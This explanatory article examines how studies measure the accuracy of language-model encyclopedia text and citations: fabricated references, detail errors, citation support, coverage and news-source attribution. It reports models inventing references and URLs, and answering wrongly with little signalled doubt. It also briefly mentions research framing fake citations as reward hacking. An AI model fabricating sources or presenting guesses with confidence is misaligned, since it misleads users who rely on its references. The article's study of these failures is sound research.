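# How accurate language models are at encyclopedia articles and citations, and what the 20 to 30 percent figures measured

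## What a reported accuracy figure counts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an encyclopedia article on almost any subject and attach a list of sources. Researchers have checked such text in many ways, and several of their results fall between 20 and 30 percent. Some of these figures are accuracy rates and others are error rates. They measure different things, and none is a general accuracy rate for language models.

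Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2025), in *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*, found that 26.5 percent of the references obtained from free chatbots were correct in every detail. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, found that nine of eleven automated research systems covered between 20 and 31 percent of the facts in the matching Wikipedia articles. These similar percentages measure different things. The first falls when a reference contains any error, such as a wrong page number, while the second falls when an article leaves out facts, such as those about its subject's childhood.

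### Where the text and its sources come from

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) attributes the persistence of factual errors to this mechanism. The likely continuation is usually true for a famous date, but the model can produce a wrong page range for an obscure journal article as fluently as the right one.

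A model writes from memory when it relies only on what it learned in training. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write whole encyclopedias this way to examine the models' own knowledge. When a model writes a reference from memory, it reconstructs the author, title and year by the same prediction that produces the rest of the article.

Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, for the model to read before or while it writes. Chatbot users know it as the "search the web" function. It gives the model real pages to cite, but the model can misread a page, and the page can be wrong.

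A deep research agent takes retrieval much further by running many searches, reading the results and writing a long report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal version that can only search the web, open a page or stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The agent opens the pages that look useful, adds their text to its evidence, and chooses its next search based on what it has read. Once it stops, it writes the report from that evidence. Yu and colleagues distinguish this from a deep search agent, which uses the same tools to find a specific answer. They say the harder part of deep research is reconciling many sources and organizing them into one consistent text.

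References, citations and statements are easy to confuse. A reference describes a cited work by its author, title, year, publication, and identifier or web address. A citation is the mark, usually a small number after a sentence, that ties a passage to a reference. Many citations can point to the same reference. A statement is one checkable assertion taken from a longer text. The sentence "The bridge opened in 1893 and cost $40,000" contains two statements.

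Counting statements rather than sentences can change the result. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a widely used method for scoring long texts, splits sentences into "atomic facts" because one sentence often mixes correct and incorrect information. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses the whole sentence as its unit and leaves finer divisions to later work. If the bridge did open in 1893 but cost $60,000 rather than the amount stated, counting statements gives one correct out of two, while counting only fully correct sentences gives zero out of one.

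### Five checks on one invented article

Suppose a model has written an encyclopedia article about a railway bridge, and human editors have written one about the same bridge. In this invented example, the model's article has 20 references and makes 50 statements, 40 of them with a citation. The human article contains 100 facts.

| Check | What the checker counts | Total | Invented article | Result |
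|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | References to works that exist | All references | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Details | References with every detail right | All references | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Support | Statements whose content appears in the cited source | Statements with a citation | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Truth | True statements | All statements | 45 of 50 | 90% |
| Coverage | Facts that the model's article shares with the human one | All facts in the human article | 25 of 100 | 25% |

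The same text can therefore be reported, with correct arithmetic, as 95, 65, 60, 90 or 25 percent accurate, or as 5, 35, 40, 10 or 75 percent inaccurate.

The simplest check is whether the cited work exists. A reference to a work that does not exist is fabricated, and the bridge article has one. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista searched for each title, in quotation marks, on Google and Google Scholar. They also compared five elements of each reference: the authors, the year, the title, the journal or publisher, and the locating data (volume, issue, pages and digital identifier). A reference counted as completely correct only if all five were right.

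Six of the bridge article's references cite real works but get details wrong. One might give the year of a book's first edition and the publisher of its third, a bibliographic error that probably wouldn't stop a reader from finding the book in a library catalog. A headline figure of "35 percent wrong references" combines these six with the one fabricated reference. The accuracy figure also depends on whether the researcher includes the fabricated reference in the total. With it, 13 of 20 references are correct, or 65 percent; without it, 13 of 19 are, or 68 percent.

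A cited source supports a statement if a reader can find the statement's content in it. Wikipedia's verifiability policy has long had a similar rule, under which a source directly supports material only if the information is explicitly present in the source. If the information is missing, editors can mark the passage "failed verification" or remove it.

Liu and colleagues took the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia and measured it with two rates for search engines that write their own answers. Citation recall is the share of statements about the outside world that their citations fully support. A statement with no citation counts as a failure. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. The two rates can differ widely. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Citations that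 each support only part of a statement count in favor of precision if together they support all of it, as when one source gives a bridge's opening date and another gives its cost.

Wang and colleagues also measure support, but they divide by only the statements they could pair with a web address. For the bridge article, 24 of 40 such statements were supported, which is the 60 percent in the table. Dividing the same 24 by all 50 statements, as citation recall does, gives 48 percent.

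A statement can be supported by its source and still be false. In February 2025, as Shao recounts, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, and cited the story, which did contain the claim. Wikipedia's policy used to describe its standard as "verifiability, not truth". True statements can also lack support. In the bridge article, 16 cited statements lack support, but only 5 statements in the whole text are false, so at least 11 of the 16 are true. A reader can't tell which ones from the cited sources. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review by an organization that trains new Wikipedia editors, makes the same point about passages that fail verification.

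Nobody has a complete list of true facts about a bridge, so the person checking whether an article is true has to choose a body of evidence, often Wikipedia, and compare each statement with it. Min and colleagues build this choice into their score, which is the share of atomic facts that a given knowledge source supports. They argue that truthfulness should depend on a source that the users consider reliable. "Confirms" is a safer word than "supports" here, because the score uses evidence the checker picked, regardless of what the article cites.

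What happens to a statement that the evidence does not mention? Min and colleagues gave their annotators two labels for any relevant fact, supported and not supported, so a fact missing from Wikipedia could land in the same group as one that Wikipedia contradicts. Saeed and Razniewski use three labels: supported, refuted and insufficient. The last is for an unverifiable statement, one that the evidence consulted neither confirms nor contradicts. With *N* statements in all, of which the evidence confirms *s*, contradicts *r* and leaves *u* undecided, they define four rates:

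- true rate = *s* / *N*
- false rate = *r* / *N*
- unverifiable rate = *u* / *N*
- precision = *s* / (*s* + *r*)

Suppose the evidence on the bridge confirms 36 of the 50 statements, contradicts 3 and doesn't settle the other 11. Of those 11, nine are true and two are false, but the checker can't determine this from the evidence. The true rate is then 72 percent, the false rate 6 percent and the unverifiable rate 22 percent. Precision, which leaves out the unverifiable statements, is 92 percent. A checker with only two labels would report that 28 percent of the statements are not supported. A reader might take this to mean that 28 percent are false, when 10 percent are. The same article therefore has an accuracy figure of 25 percent, for coverage, and an error figure of 28 percent, for unconfirmed statements.

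These rates also give every statement equal weight, which Min and colleagues state as an assumption of their method. In the bridge article, naming the wrong engineer counts as one error among 50 statements, and so does naming the wrong shade of paint.

To measure coverage, Wang and colleagues work in the opposite direction, using a language model to turn the human-written Wikipedia article into a list of facts. For each fact, they retrieve the ten most closely related statements in the machine-written article and pass them to a judge model, a language model used to decide whether another model's statement is correct or supported. A fact scores 1 if the statements agree with it and 0 if they omit or contradict it. Coverage is the share of the Wikipedia article's facts that score 1. A score of 25 out of 100 therefore does not show how many of the remaining facts the model left out and how many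 it got wrong. Correct material that is not in the Wikipedia article does not raise the score.

An article can be entirely accurate but cover very little. A one-line article giving only the bridge's correct opening date would be 100 percent true and would cover 1 percent of the human article. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts. In *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper presenting their encyclopedia's website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) caution that a text with high precision may still be incomplete or misleadingly organized.

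### False, unsupported, unverifiable or absent

When a study reports that some share of a text is "not accurate", it can mean that statements are false, unsupported or unverifiable, or that facts are missing. The bridge article would be false if it said that the bridge opened in 1893, when it opened in 1896. If it named the right engineer but cited a county history that never mentions the engineer, the statement would be unsupported, and an editor could repair it with a better source. If it gave a wage for the first signalman that appears in none of the documents consulted, the figure would be unverifiable, since it may be in a railway archive or the model may have made it up. The article might also leave out the flood that closed the bridge for two years. Omissions are the hardest fault for an ordinary reader to notice, because the page contains nothing to check. The categories overlap,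 since a false statement can also lack support.

The word "hallucination" obscures these differences. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies answers to general questions might call it correct. The paper's definition therefore requires evaluators to specify what they take as the truth, what information the model could see, and which source prevails when two conflict. Under this definition, a claim whose truth is unknown is not a hallucination. Summarization researchers have often applied the label more strictly, to anything the source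 document does not support, even when it is true.

So the bridge article's hallucination rate is 5 percent if "hallucination" means fabricated references, 6 percent if it means statements that the evidence contradicts, 28 percent if it means statements that the evidence does not confirm, and 40 percent if it means cited statements without support. A hallucination rate is of little use unless the researchers say what they counted and out of what total.

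## References a model writes from memory

A language model can write a correctly formatted reading list without any documents to consult. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) describes a model's reference to an article that was never published, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", credited to Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others in a marketing journal in 2010. The journal exists, Chitturi and Raghunathan are real authors, and a real paper has "RFM and CLV" in its title. The model seems to have merged several genuine references.

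Other fabrications are cruder. When Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista asked Microsoft's Copilot for ten references in each of five fields, it gave the same ten sets of authors, dates, volume, issue and page numbers each time and changed only the titles and journals. For example, it listed a 2013 article by Green and Brown in volume 27, issue 4, pages 201–215, for mechanical design, organic photovoltaics and eighteenth-century French painting.

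### From a prompt to a percentage

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) used a procedure that most later studies follow in some form. In April 2023 they had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short papers on 42 topics that a first-year college student might choose, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They asked for about 2,000 words and at least five scholarly sources in each paper. The 84 papers contained 636 references.

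Walters and Wilder then searched for every cited work in Google Scholar, WorldCat, PubMed, Scopus, publishers' websites and several other places. If they found a work whose title and authors matched or nearly matched, they counted the reference as real, even if the model had named the wrong journal. If they found nothing, they checked the cited volume and issue before calling the article fabricated. They also recorded bibliographic errors in the real references, so each reference was classed as fabricated, real with an error, or correct.

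GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18 percent of its 414. Among the real references, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's had a substantive error, such as a wrong year or page range. Overall, about 26 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 62 percent of GPT-4's were real and free of such errors. GPT-4 fabricated 8 percent of the books it cited and 70 percent of the book chapters, although it cited only 23 chapters.

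A second early study, *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues, 2024), found similar rates, with 39 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 23 percent of GPT-4's being fictional. But GPT-4 labeled 84 percent of its fictional references as fictional, while GPT-3.5 labeled only 12 percent. If only unlabeled fictional references are counted, the rates fall to 34 percent for GPT-3.5 and under 4 percent for GPT-4.

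Researchers still sort references into the same three groups. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* applied them to 298 references on a skin disease. ChatGPT supplied 152 of these and Claude 43, so ChatGPT would count more than three times as much as Claude in a pooled rate. Some studies also make sure that the model is working from memory. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, researchers disabled retrieval, asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, and had two specialists check each of the 300 results.

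### Where an error becomes a fabrication

A model usually gets a reference only partly right, so researchers need a rule for how many errors make it count as fabricated. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By this rule, GPT-4 hallucinated 34 of 119 references (28.6 percent), GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6 percent, and Google's Bard 91.4 percent.

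Larger studies use software to check whether references are real. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 331,809 references from 13 models by comparing titles alone. Their program counts the single-character changes needed to turn the model's title into the closest real one, and accepts the reference as valid if the titles are more than 90 percent similar. It ignores wrong authors and years because Xu and colleagues wanted to find untraceable works rather than bibliographic errors.

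Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, searched three scholarly databases for 69,557 references from ten models and gave each reference a score out of 100:

score = 60 × *title* + 20 × *authors* + 20 × *year*

Each term runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. The title term is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored 80 points or more, and as hallucinated if it scored less.

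Suppose a real article is titled "Railway bridges and rural trade in northern Ohio", and a model cites it as "Railroad bridges and rural commerce in northern Ohio" but gets the author and year right. The two titles contain ten different words between them and share six, so the title term is 0.6 and the score is 36 + 20 + 20 = 76. Another model gets the title right but the author and year wrong, for a score of 60. The four studies would classify these two references as follows.

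| Rule | Two title words wrong, rest right | Title right, author and year wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder: title and authors match or nearly match | Real, with an error | Fabricated |
| Chelli and colleagues: fewer than two of three details wrong | Real | Hallucinated |
| Xu and colleagues: title more than 90 percent similar | Invalid | Valid |
| Naser: at least 80 points | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

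Naser's hallucination rates depend heavily on the cutoff. At 80 points, 42 percent of all the references count as hallucinated, with rates ranging from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Naser lowered the cutoff to 65, the overall rate fell to about 17 percent and Haiku's fell to 22.8 percent. A search-enabled model checked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were genuine, so most of the reclassified references were probably real. Only 6 percent of the references that Naser classed as hallucinated resembled nothing in the databases. The lower cutoff is therefore closer to what most readers mean by a made-up reference, while the higher one also includes many garbled titles.

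A database search can also fail because the databases don't cover the field. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), checks of academic and medical references almost always give a clear answer, while legal references come out as unverifiable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones. The study's main count does not treat unverifiable references as fabricated, so its 17.87 percent fabrication rate for legal references under a neutral prompt partly reflects references that the checkers could not settle. The study's main conclusion held when all of these were counted as fabricated, but a reader interested in the legal rate itself would need to see it calculated both ways.

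### Matching someone else's reading list

Chelli and colleagues also reported a "precision" of 13.4 percent for GPT-4. They tested models on 11 systematic reviews of shoulder injuries. A systematic review gathers all the research on a question that meets fixed criteria. The researchers gave the models each review's criteria and asked them to name the studies it had included. Precision was the share of a model's references that appeared in the review's own list, 16 of 119 for GPT-4. It is easy to misread this as the share of references that were correct.

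Of the 119 references, 34 were hallucinated, and 69 of the other 85 were missing from the reviews' lists. Those 69 might include real studies that the reviewers had rejected or that were published after they had finished. The 13.4 percent therefore measures how well GPT-4 reproduced the reviewers' selection, and the 28.6 percent is the share of its references that were hallucinated.

Newer chatbots with web search do far better at this task. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put questions from 20 new systematic reviews of medical research by the organization Cochrane to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, 62 percent of the identifiable studies in an answer were on the matching review's list, and an answer contained 39 percent of the studies on that list. GPT-5.5 found 63 percent of the listed studies, and Gemini found 17 percent.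 The improvement over GPT-4 can't be attributed to the models alone, because the topics differed and the newer chatbots could search. A wrong volume number also did not matter here, as long as the citation clearly pointed to one study.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, combined this kind of matching with a check of identifiers. They gave five free chatbots the abstracts of 40 articles from leading medical journals and requested ten references for each, 2,000 in all. A reference could earn a point for a correct DOI (a permanent code that links to an article online), a correct PubMed number, a correct Google Scholar link, and an appearance in the original article's own reference list. The researchers found that 47.8 percent of the references earned no points, which they called a "complete miss".

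The complete misses, nearly half of the references, can include real and relevant papers as well as fabricated references. A real paper counts as a complete miss if the chatbot got all three identifiers wrong and the article doesn't cite it. Identifiers are hard to produce from memory, and only 31 percent of the references had a correct DOI. The rate of complete misses ranged from 11.2 percent for Grok to 78.5 percent for Gemini.

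### How 56 percent became "nearly two-thirds"

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025. For each of three mental disorders, they requested a general overview and a specialized review of digital treatments. They looked up all 176 references using a procedure close to Walters and Wilder's.

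| Disorder | References | Fabricated | Real with errors | Correct | Fabricated or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 | 23 | 41 | 40% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 | 17 | 26 | 57% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 79% |
| All three | 176 | 35 | 64 | 77 | 56% |

GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references (19.9 percent). Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45.4 percent) had errors. In total, 99 of the 176 (56 percent) were fabricated or had errors.

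Many readers learned of the study through a larger figure, which Petrova (2025) reported for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors*. The paper's abstract also gives the share of fabricated or inaccurate citations as "nearly two-thirds".

Two mistaken calculations could produce that figure. One adds 19.9 and 45.4 percent to get 65.3 percent, but the first is a percentage of all 176 references and the second is a percentage of the 141 real ones. The 64 flawed references are 36.4 percent of all 176, and adding 19.9 percent gives the correct total of 56 percent. The other calculation relies on an error in the paper's discussion, which describes the 77 accurate references as the ones with errors. Adding those 77 to the 35 fabricated ones gives 112 of 176, or 64 percent. The paper does not show which calculation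 led to the phrase. Another misprint in the abstract affects comparisons between topics. It gives the accuracy of real references on body dysmorphic disorder as 59 percent, while the results give 10 of 34, or 29 percent.

ChatGPT fabricated one in five references, and others cited real works but got details wrong. Together, these made up 56.2 percent of the references. The technology site Tech.co (2025) reported this total correctly in its article, but wrongly stated in the headline that ChatGPT "fabricates" references more than half the time.

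A working DOI is weak evidence that a reference is real. In this study, GPT-4o attached a DOI to 33 of its fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A program that tests only whether a DOI works would have accepted all 21 references.

### Getting every detail right

A model can get most details right and still score low if only perfect references count. Suppose each reference has five details, and a model gets each detail right 77 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would get all five right in only about 27 percent of references (0.77⁵ ≈ 0.27).

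The figure of 26.5 percent fully correct references comes from such a rule. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista collected their 400 references between February 7 and 9, 2025, from the free versions of eight chatbots, which then ran on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 (in Copilot), DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3, Mistral Large and Perplexity's Sonar. The paper later appeared in a 2026 issue of the *Journal of Data and Information Science*, so it may be cited as a 2026 study even though the chatbots are from early 2025.

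Of the references, 26.5 percent were fully correct, 33.8 percent were real but had at least one error, and 39.8 percent were wrong or fabricated. On average, a reference had errors in two of its five details, so 60 percent of the details were right. If the errors had been independent of one another, at most 8 percent of the references would have been fully correct. The actual share was three times as high because the errors were concentrated in some chatbots' references. Copilot averaged 4.2 errors per reference and Grok 0.4.

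For the two most reliable chatbots, multiplying the accuracy per detail predicts the share of perfect references quite well. Grok averaged 0.4 errors per reference, which means it got 92 percent of the details right. Raising 0.92 to the fifth power gives 66 percent, and 60 percent of its references were actually perfect. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 47 percent, against an actual 48. Neither chatbot fabricated any references, so their errors were scattered mistakes in real ones.

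The overall 26.5 percent therefore describes this set of eight chatbots better than it describes any one of them. Copilot fabricated all 50 of its references, Perplexity 72 percent and Claude 64 percent, while ChatGPT fabricated 38 percent and Gemini 12 percent. Of the 350 references from the seven chatbots other than Copilot, 30 percent were fully correct.

Accuracy figures also depend on how many details a study checks. Walters and Wilder left DOI errors out of their main count. Linardon and colleagues included them, and found that GPT-4o got the DOI wrong more often than any other detail, in 38 percent of the real references where they could check it. The gap between GPT-4's 62 percent without substantive errors in 2023 and GPT-4o's 44 percent fully correct in 2025 comes partly from this stricter list and partly from the more specialized topics, so the two figures do not show that the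 newer model was worse.

### Well-known works and obscure ones

In the mental health study, GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of its references on major depression, 28 percent on binge eating disorder and 29 percent on body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues chose these disorders because researchers have written much more about depression than about body dysmorphic disorder. In the general overview of depression, GPT-4o fabricated 1 of 35 references.

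They attribute this to the model having seen the references for a popular subject many times in training. Other evidence fits this explanation. Among Naser's four fields, the rate was lowest for language processing and artificial intelligence, at 26.6 percent, and highest for structural engineering, at 50.1 percent. Engineers publish mostly in subscription journals, while much of the literature on AI is free online. Xu and colleagues found a similar spread across 40 areas of computer science, from an average of 29 percent invalid references in research on language to 80 percent in research on digital libraries. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, had 2.6 percent invalid references in computer vision.

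Models make more errors when citing recent works, since fewer texts mention them and some came out after the model's training ended. In Xu and colleagues' data, 28 percent of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99 percent of those dated 2025. In Naser's study, every model fabricated a larger share of references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works (74.1 percent overall) than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones (55.0 percent). Both rates are higher than the study's overall rate of 42 percent, so they cannot describe the full set of references, and the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

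Models sometimes fabricate a smaller share of references on narrower topics. GPT-4o fabricated 46 percent of its references in a specialized review of binge eating disorder and 17 percent in a general one, but for body dysmorphic disorder the specialized review had the lower rate, 24 percent compared with 32 percent. With as few as 17 references in a review, a handful of them can reverse such a comparison. But Lehr and colleagues found, in a much larger set, that fabrication rose as topics narrowed, then fell again for the narrowest.

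Differences between types of publication can also look like differences between subjects. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista found fabrication rates of 52.5 percent in engineering and 26.3 percent in the humanities. But chatbots mostly recommended books in the humanities and more journal articles in engineering, and across all fields 12.9 percent of the books were wrong or fabricated, compared with 78 percent of the articles. Books may fare better because a famous textbook appears in thousands of documents. The lower rate in the humanities may therefore come largely from the field's reliance on books.

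The real works a model names also tend to be well known. Algaba and colleagues removed the citations from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest the missing references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) recounts that 64 to 68 percent of the suggested references existed, and that these were far more heavily cited than the papers' original references. In a later study, GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers across many disciplines, and 40 to 50 percent of them existed. About 90 percent of those that existed were among the most-cited tenth of works in their field.

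Repetition in training also makes models repeat real references more consistently than fabricated ones. Naser ran each prompt three times. When a model gave the same reference at least twice, it matched a real work 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.6 percent for references that appeared once. When at least three models named the same title, the match rate was 95.6 percent. Checking for this agreement is a useful first filter for a long list of references, though it would reject correct references to obscure works.

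### Whether newer models fabricate less

Newer models don't always fabricate references less often than their predecessors. GPT-4 fabricated a third as often as GPT-3.5, and in Naser's test the rate fell from 45.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 percent for its successor, GPT-5-mini. But the rate rose from 48.8 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 percent for Haiku 4.5, and it still rose, from 19.2 to 22.8 percent, with the more lenient cutoff. Most of the ten models were small and inexpensive. In both families where Naser could compare sizes, the larger model fabricated less.

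*ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics problems, compared the references in answers from four pairs of older and newer models, none with internet access. The fabricated share rose from 10.2 to 20.1 percent in the DeepSeek pair and from 5.3 to 13.8 percent in the Kimi pair. It stayed level in one Qwen pair and fell from 22.2 to 14.7 percent in the other. But the newer models all cited far more, so the number of fabricated references per answer rose in every pair. The researchers suspect that developers now train models to search for sources routinely, and that models without a search tool invent what they would otherwise have looked up. They did not test this explanation.

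The broadest recent test, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), also ran without web search. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2 to 98.4 percent across the models. Even the five models first released in 2026 fabricated more responses (35.3 percent) than they got correct in every detail (31.8 percent).

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in that study, but it declined to answer about half the time. Declining is good behavior when a model can't give a correct reference, but it means the rate depends on whether refusals are counted. If a model answers half of 100 requests with one reference each and fabricates 10 of them, its rate is 10 percent of all responses and 20 percent of the references it gave. Readers need both figures to compare it with a model that always answers.

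Rankings from one study also carry over poorly to the next. Grok-3 fabricated nothing in February 2025, and Grok had the fewest complete misses among the free chatbots on medical papers. In the test by Xu and colleagues, however, 80 percent of Grok-4-Fast's references were invalid, near the bottom of 13 models that ranged from 14 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 95 percent (Tencent's Hunyuan). All its references in artificial intelligence were invalid, mostly because it had combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt. Claude's results improved, from 64 percent fabricated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 22 percent invalid with Claude Sonnet 4. The studies tested different versions of the models and made different requests. Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in a strict data format, and they present their rates as a controlled baseline rather than an estimate of what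 ordinary users encounter.

In Naser's test, the models fabricated references only when asked for sources. When Naser put the same topics to them without requesting sources, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference.

### What web search changes

A search tool should remove the need to remember a reference, but there is less evidence for this than one would expect, because most of the studies either turned search off or did not control whether the chatbots used it. Gao and colleagues do not report whether their chatbots searched, and Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista tested each free chatbot as a student would find it.

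Xu and colleagues compared models with and without online search and found no consistent effect on the share of invalid references. But they turned on step-by-step reasoning together with search, so one could have lowered the share while the other raised it. A request for 30 references on a whole field may also be too broad to prompt a model to look up particular works.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic data. They forced web search on. The models got 83.6 percent of the details right, but only 50.9 percent of the references were entirely correct. Each reference had up to nine details, so if the errors had been independent, only about a fifth of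 the references would have been entirely correct. Here too the errors clustered, because a model that found the wrong paper got the authors, title and venue wrong together.

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for very recent papers than for highly cited ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search, because searching would have closed that gap if it made up for missing knowledge. But in one of their own checks, GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7 percent for those published in 2025 to 34.6 percent for those published in 2026. Memory can't explain that drop, because GPT-5's training ended before any of these papers appeared. A second cause could be that search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers.

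Asking a chatbot to check its own references helps little. Gao and colleagues followed every request with a second prompt to confirm the identifiers, but 47.8 percent of the references were still complete misses. Xu and colleagues had 13 models judge 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, with search switched on. The models were right 38 percent of the time on average, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

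A fixed database lookup works better. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a program that fetches the publisher's record for a paper, then had the models use it to revise their first attempt. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent, and the revision introduced errors in less than 1 percent of the details.

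## Naming the source of a given passage

In the tests described so far, researchers gave a model a topic and asked for references. Other researchers give a system a passage and ask where it comes from. The passage may be a few sentences from a newspaper article, for which the system has to name the newspaper, headline and web address. In other tests it is a sentence from a research paper with its citation blanked out, and the system has to name the cited paper.

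This task tests search and identification, and the truth of the passage doesn't affect the score. If a newspaper wrongly reported that the invented railway bridge opened in 1893, a system passes by naming that newspaper. A system that could answer every question about the bridge correctly could still fail because it can't identify which of four newspapers printed the sentence. For an ordinary question about the bridge, any of the four might do as a source. A failure rate on this task is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot's answers are false or how often a linked page supports them.

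A chatbot can answer most questions about an article correctly without citing it, so how often it names the source can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, used a model to turn same-day BBC News articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions, and put them to six chatbots with web search in February 2026. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4 percent correctly but never cited the BBC. GPT-5 answered 85.0 percent correctly and cited the BBC 0.2 percent of the time. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and these chatbots mostly found the same facts elsewhere. The multiple-choice format inflated the scores, which fell by 16 to 17 points on average in a one-day check where the chatbots had to write their own answers.

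### Sixteen hundred queries about news articles

The best-known result on this task comes from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar reported in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 6, 2025) that eight AI search tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60 percent of queries.

They picked 20 news publishers, took ten articles at random from each, and chose an excerpt from every article by hand. They then gave each of the 200 excerpts to ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok 2, Grok 3 and Gemini, for 1,600 queries in all. Each tool had to return the article's headline, original publisher, publication date and web address. The researchers scored three things (the article, the publisher and the address) and gave each response one of six labels:

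- **Correct:** all three were right.
- **Correct but incomplete:** some were right and the rest were missing.
- **Partially incorrect:** some were right and others were wrong.
- **Completely incorrect:** all three were wrong or missing.
- **Not provided:** the tool gave no information.
- **Crawler blocked:** the publisher bars the tool's crawler from its site.

Perplexity answered 37 percent of its queries incorrectly and Grok 3 answered 94 percent incorrectly, so the overall figure represents neither of them well. The tools also made different kinds of errors. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Grok 3 often identified the right article but made up its URL, and 154 of the citations in its 200 answers led to error pages. More than half of Gemini's responses also contained broken or made-up URLs, which were much rarer with the other six tools.

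Dead links greatly affect the main figure if it includes partially incorrect answers, as the Tow Center's earlier count for ChatGPT did. An answer with the right headline and publisher but a dead link would then count as an error, even though a reader could use it to find the article in seconds. Some tools also linked to a copy on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the publisher's page, so the reader gets the same text but the publisher loses a visitor.

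The percentages are shares of all queries, so refusals lower the error rate, as they did for Claude Opus 4.8 in the biomedical test. Copilot declined more than half of the queries, so its error rate had to be below 50 percent. ChatGPT never declined, misidentified 134 articles, and signaled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 declined less than their free counterparts, so they gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

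The researchers deliberately included publishers that block AI crawlers, and they expected a tool without access to an article to respond that it couldn't identify the source. Perplexity Pro nevertheless identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked it, possibly through copies or quotations on other sites. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. The 60 percent figure therefore includes both failed searches and guesses about pages that a tool may not have had permission to read.

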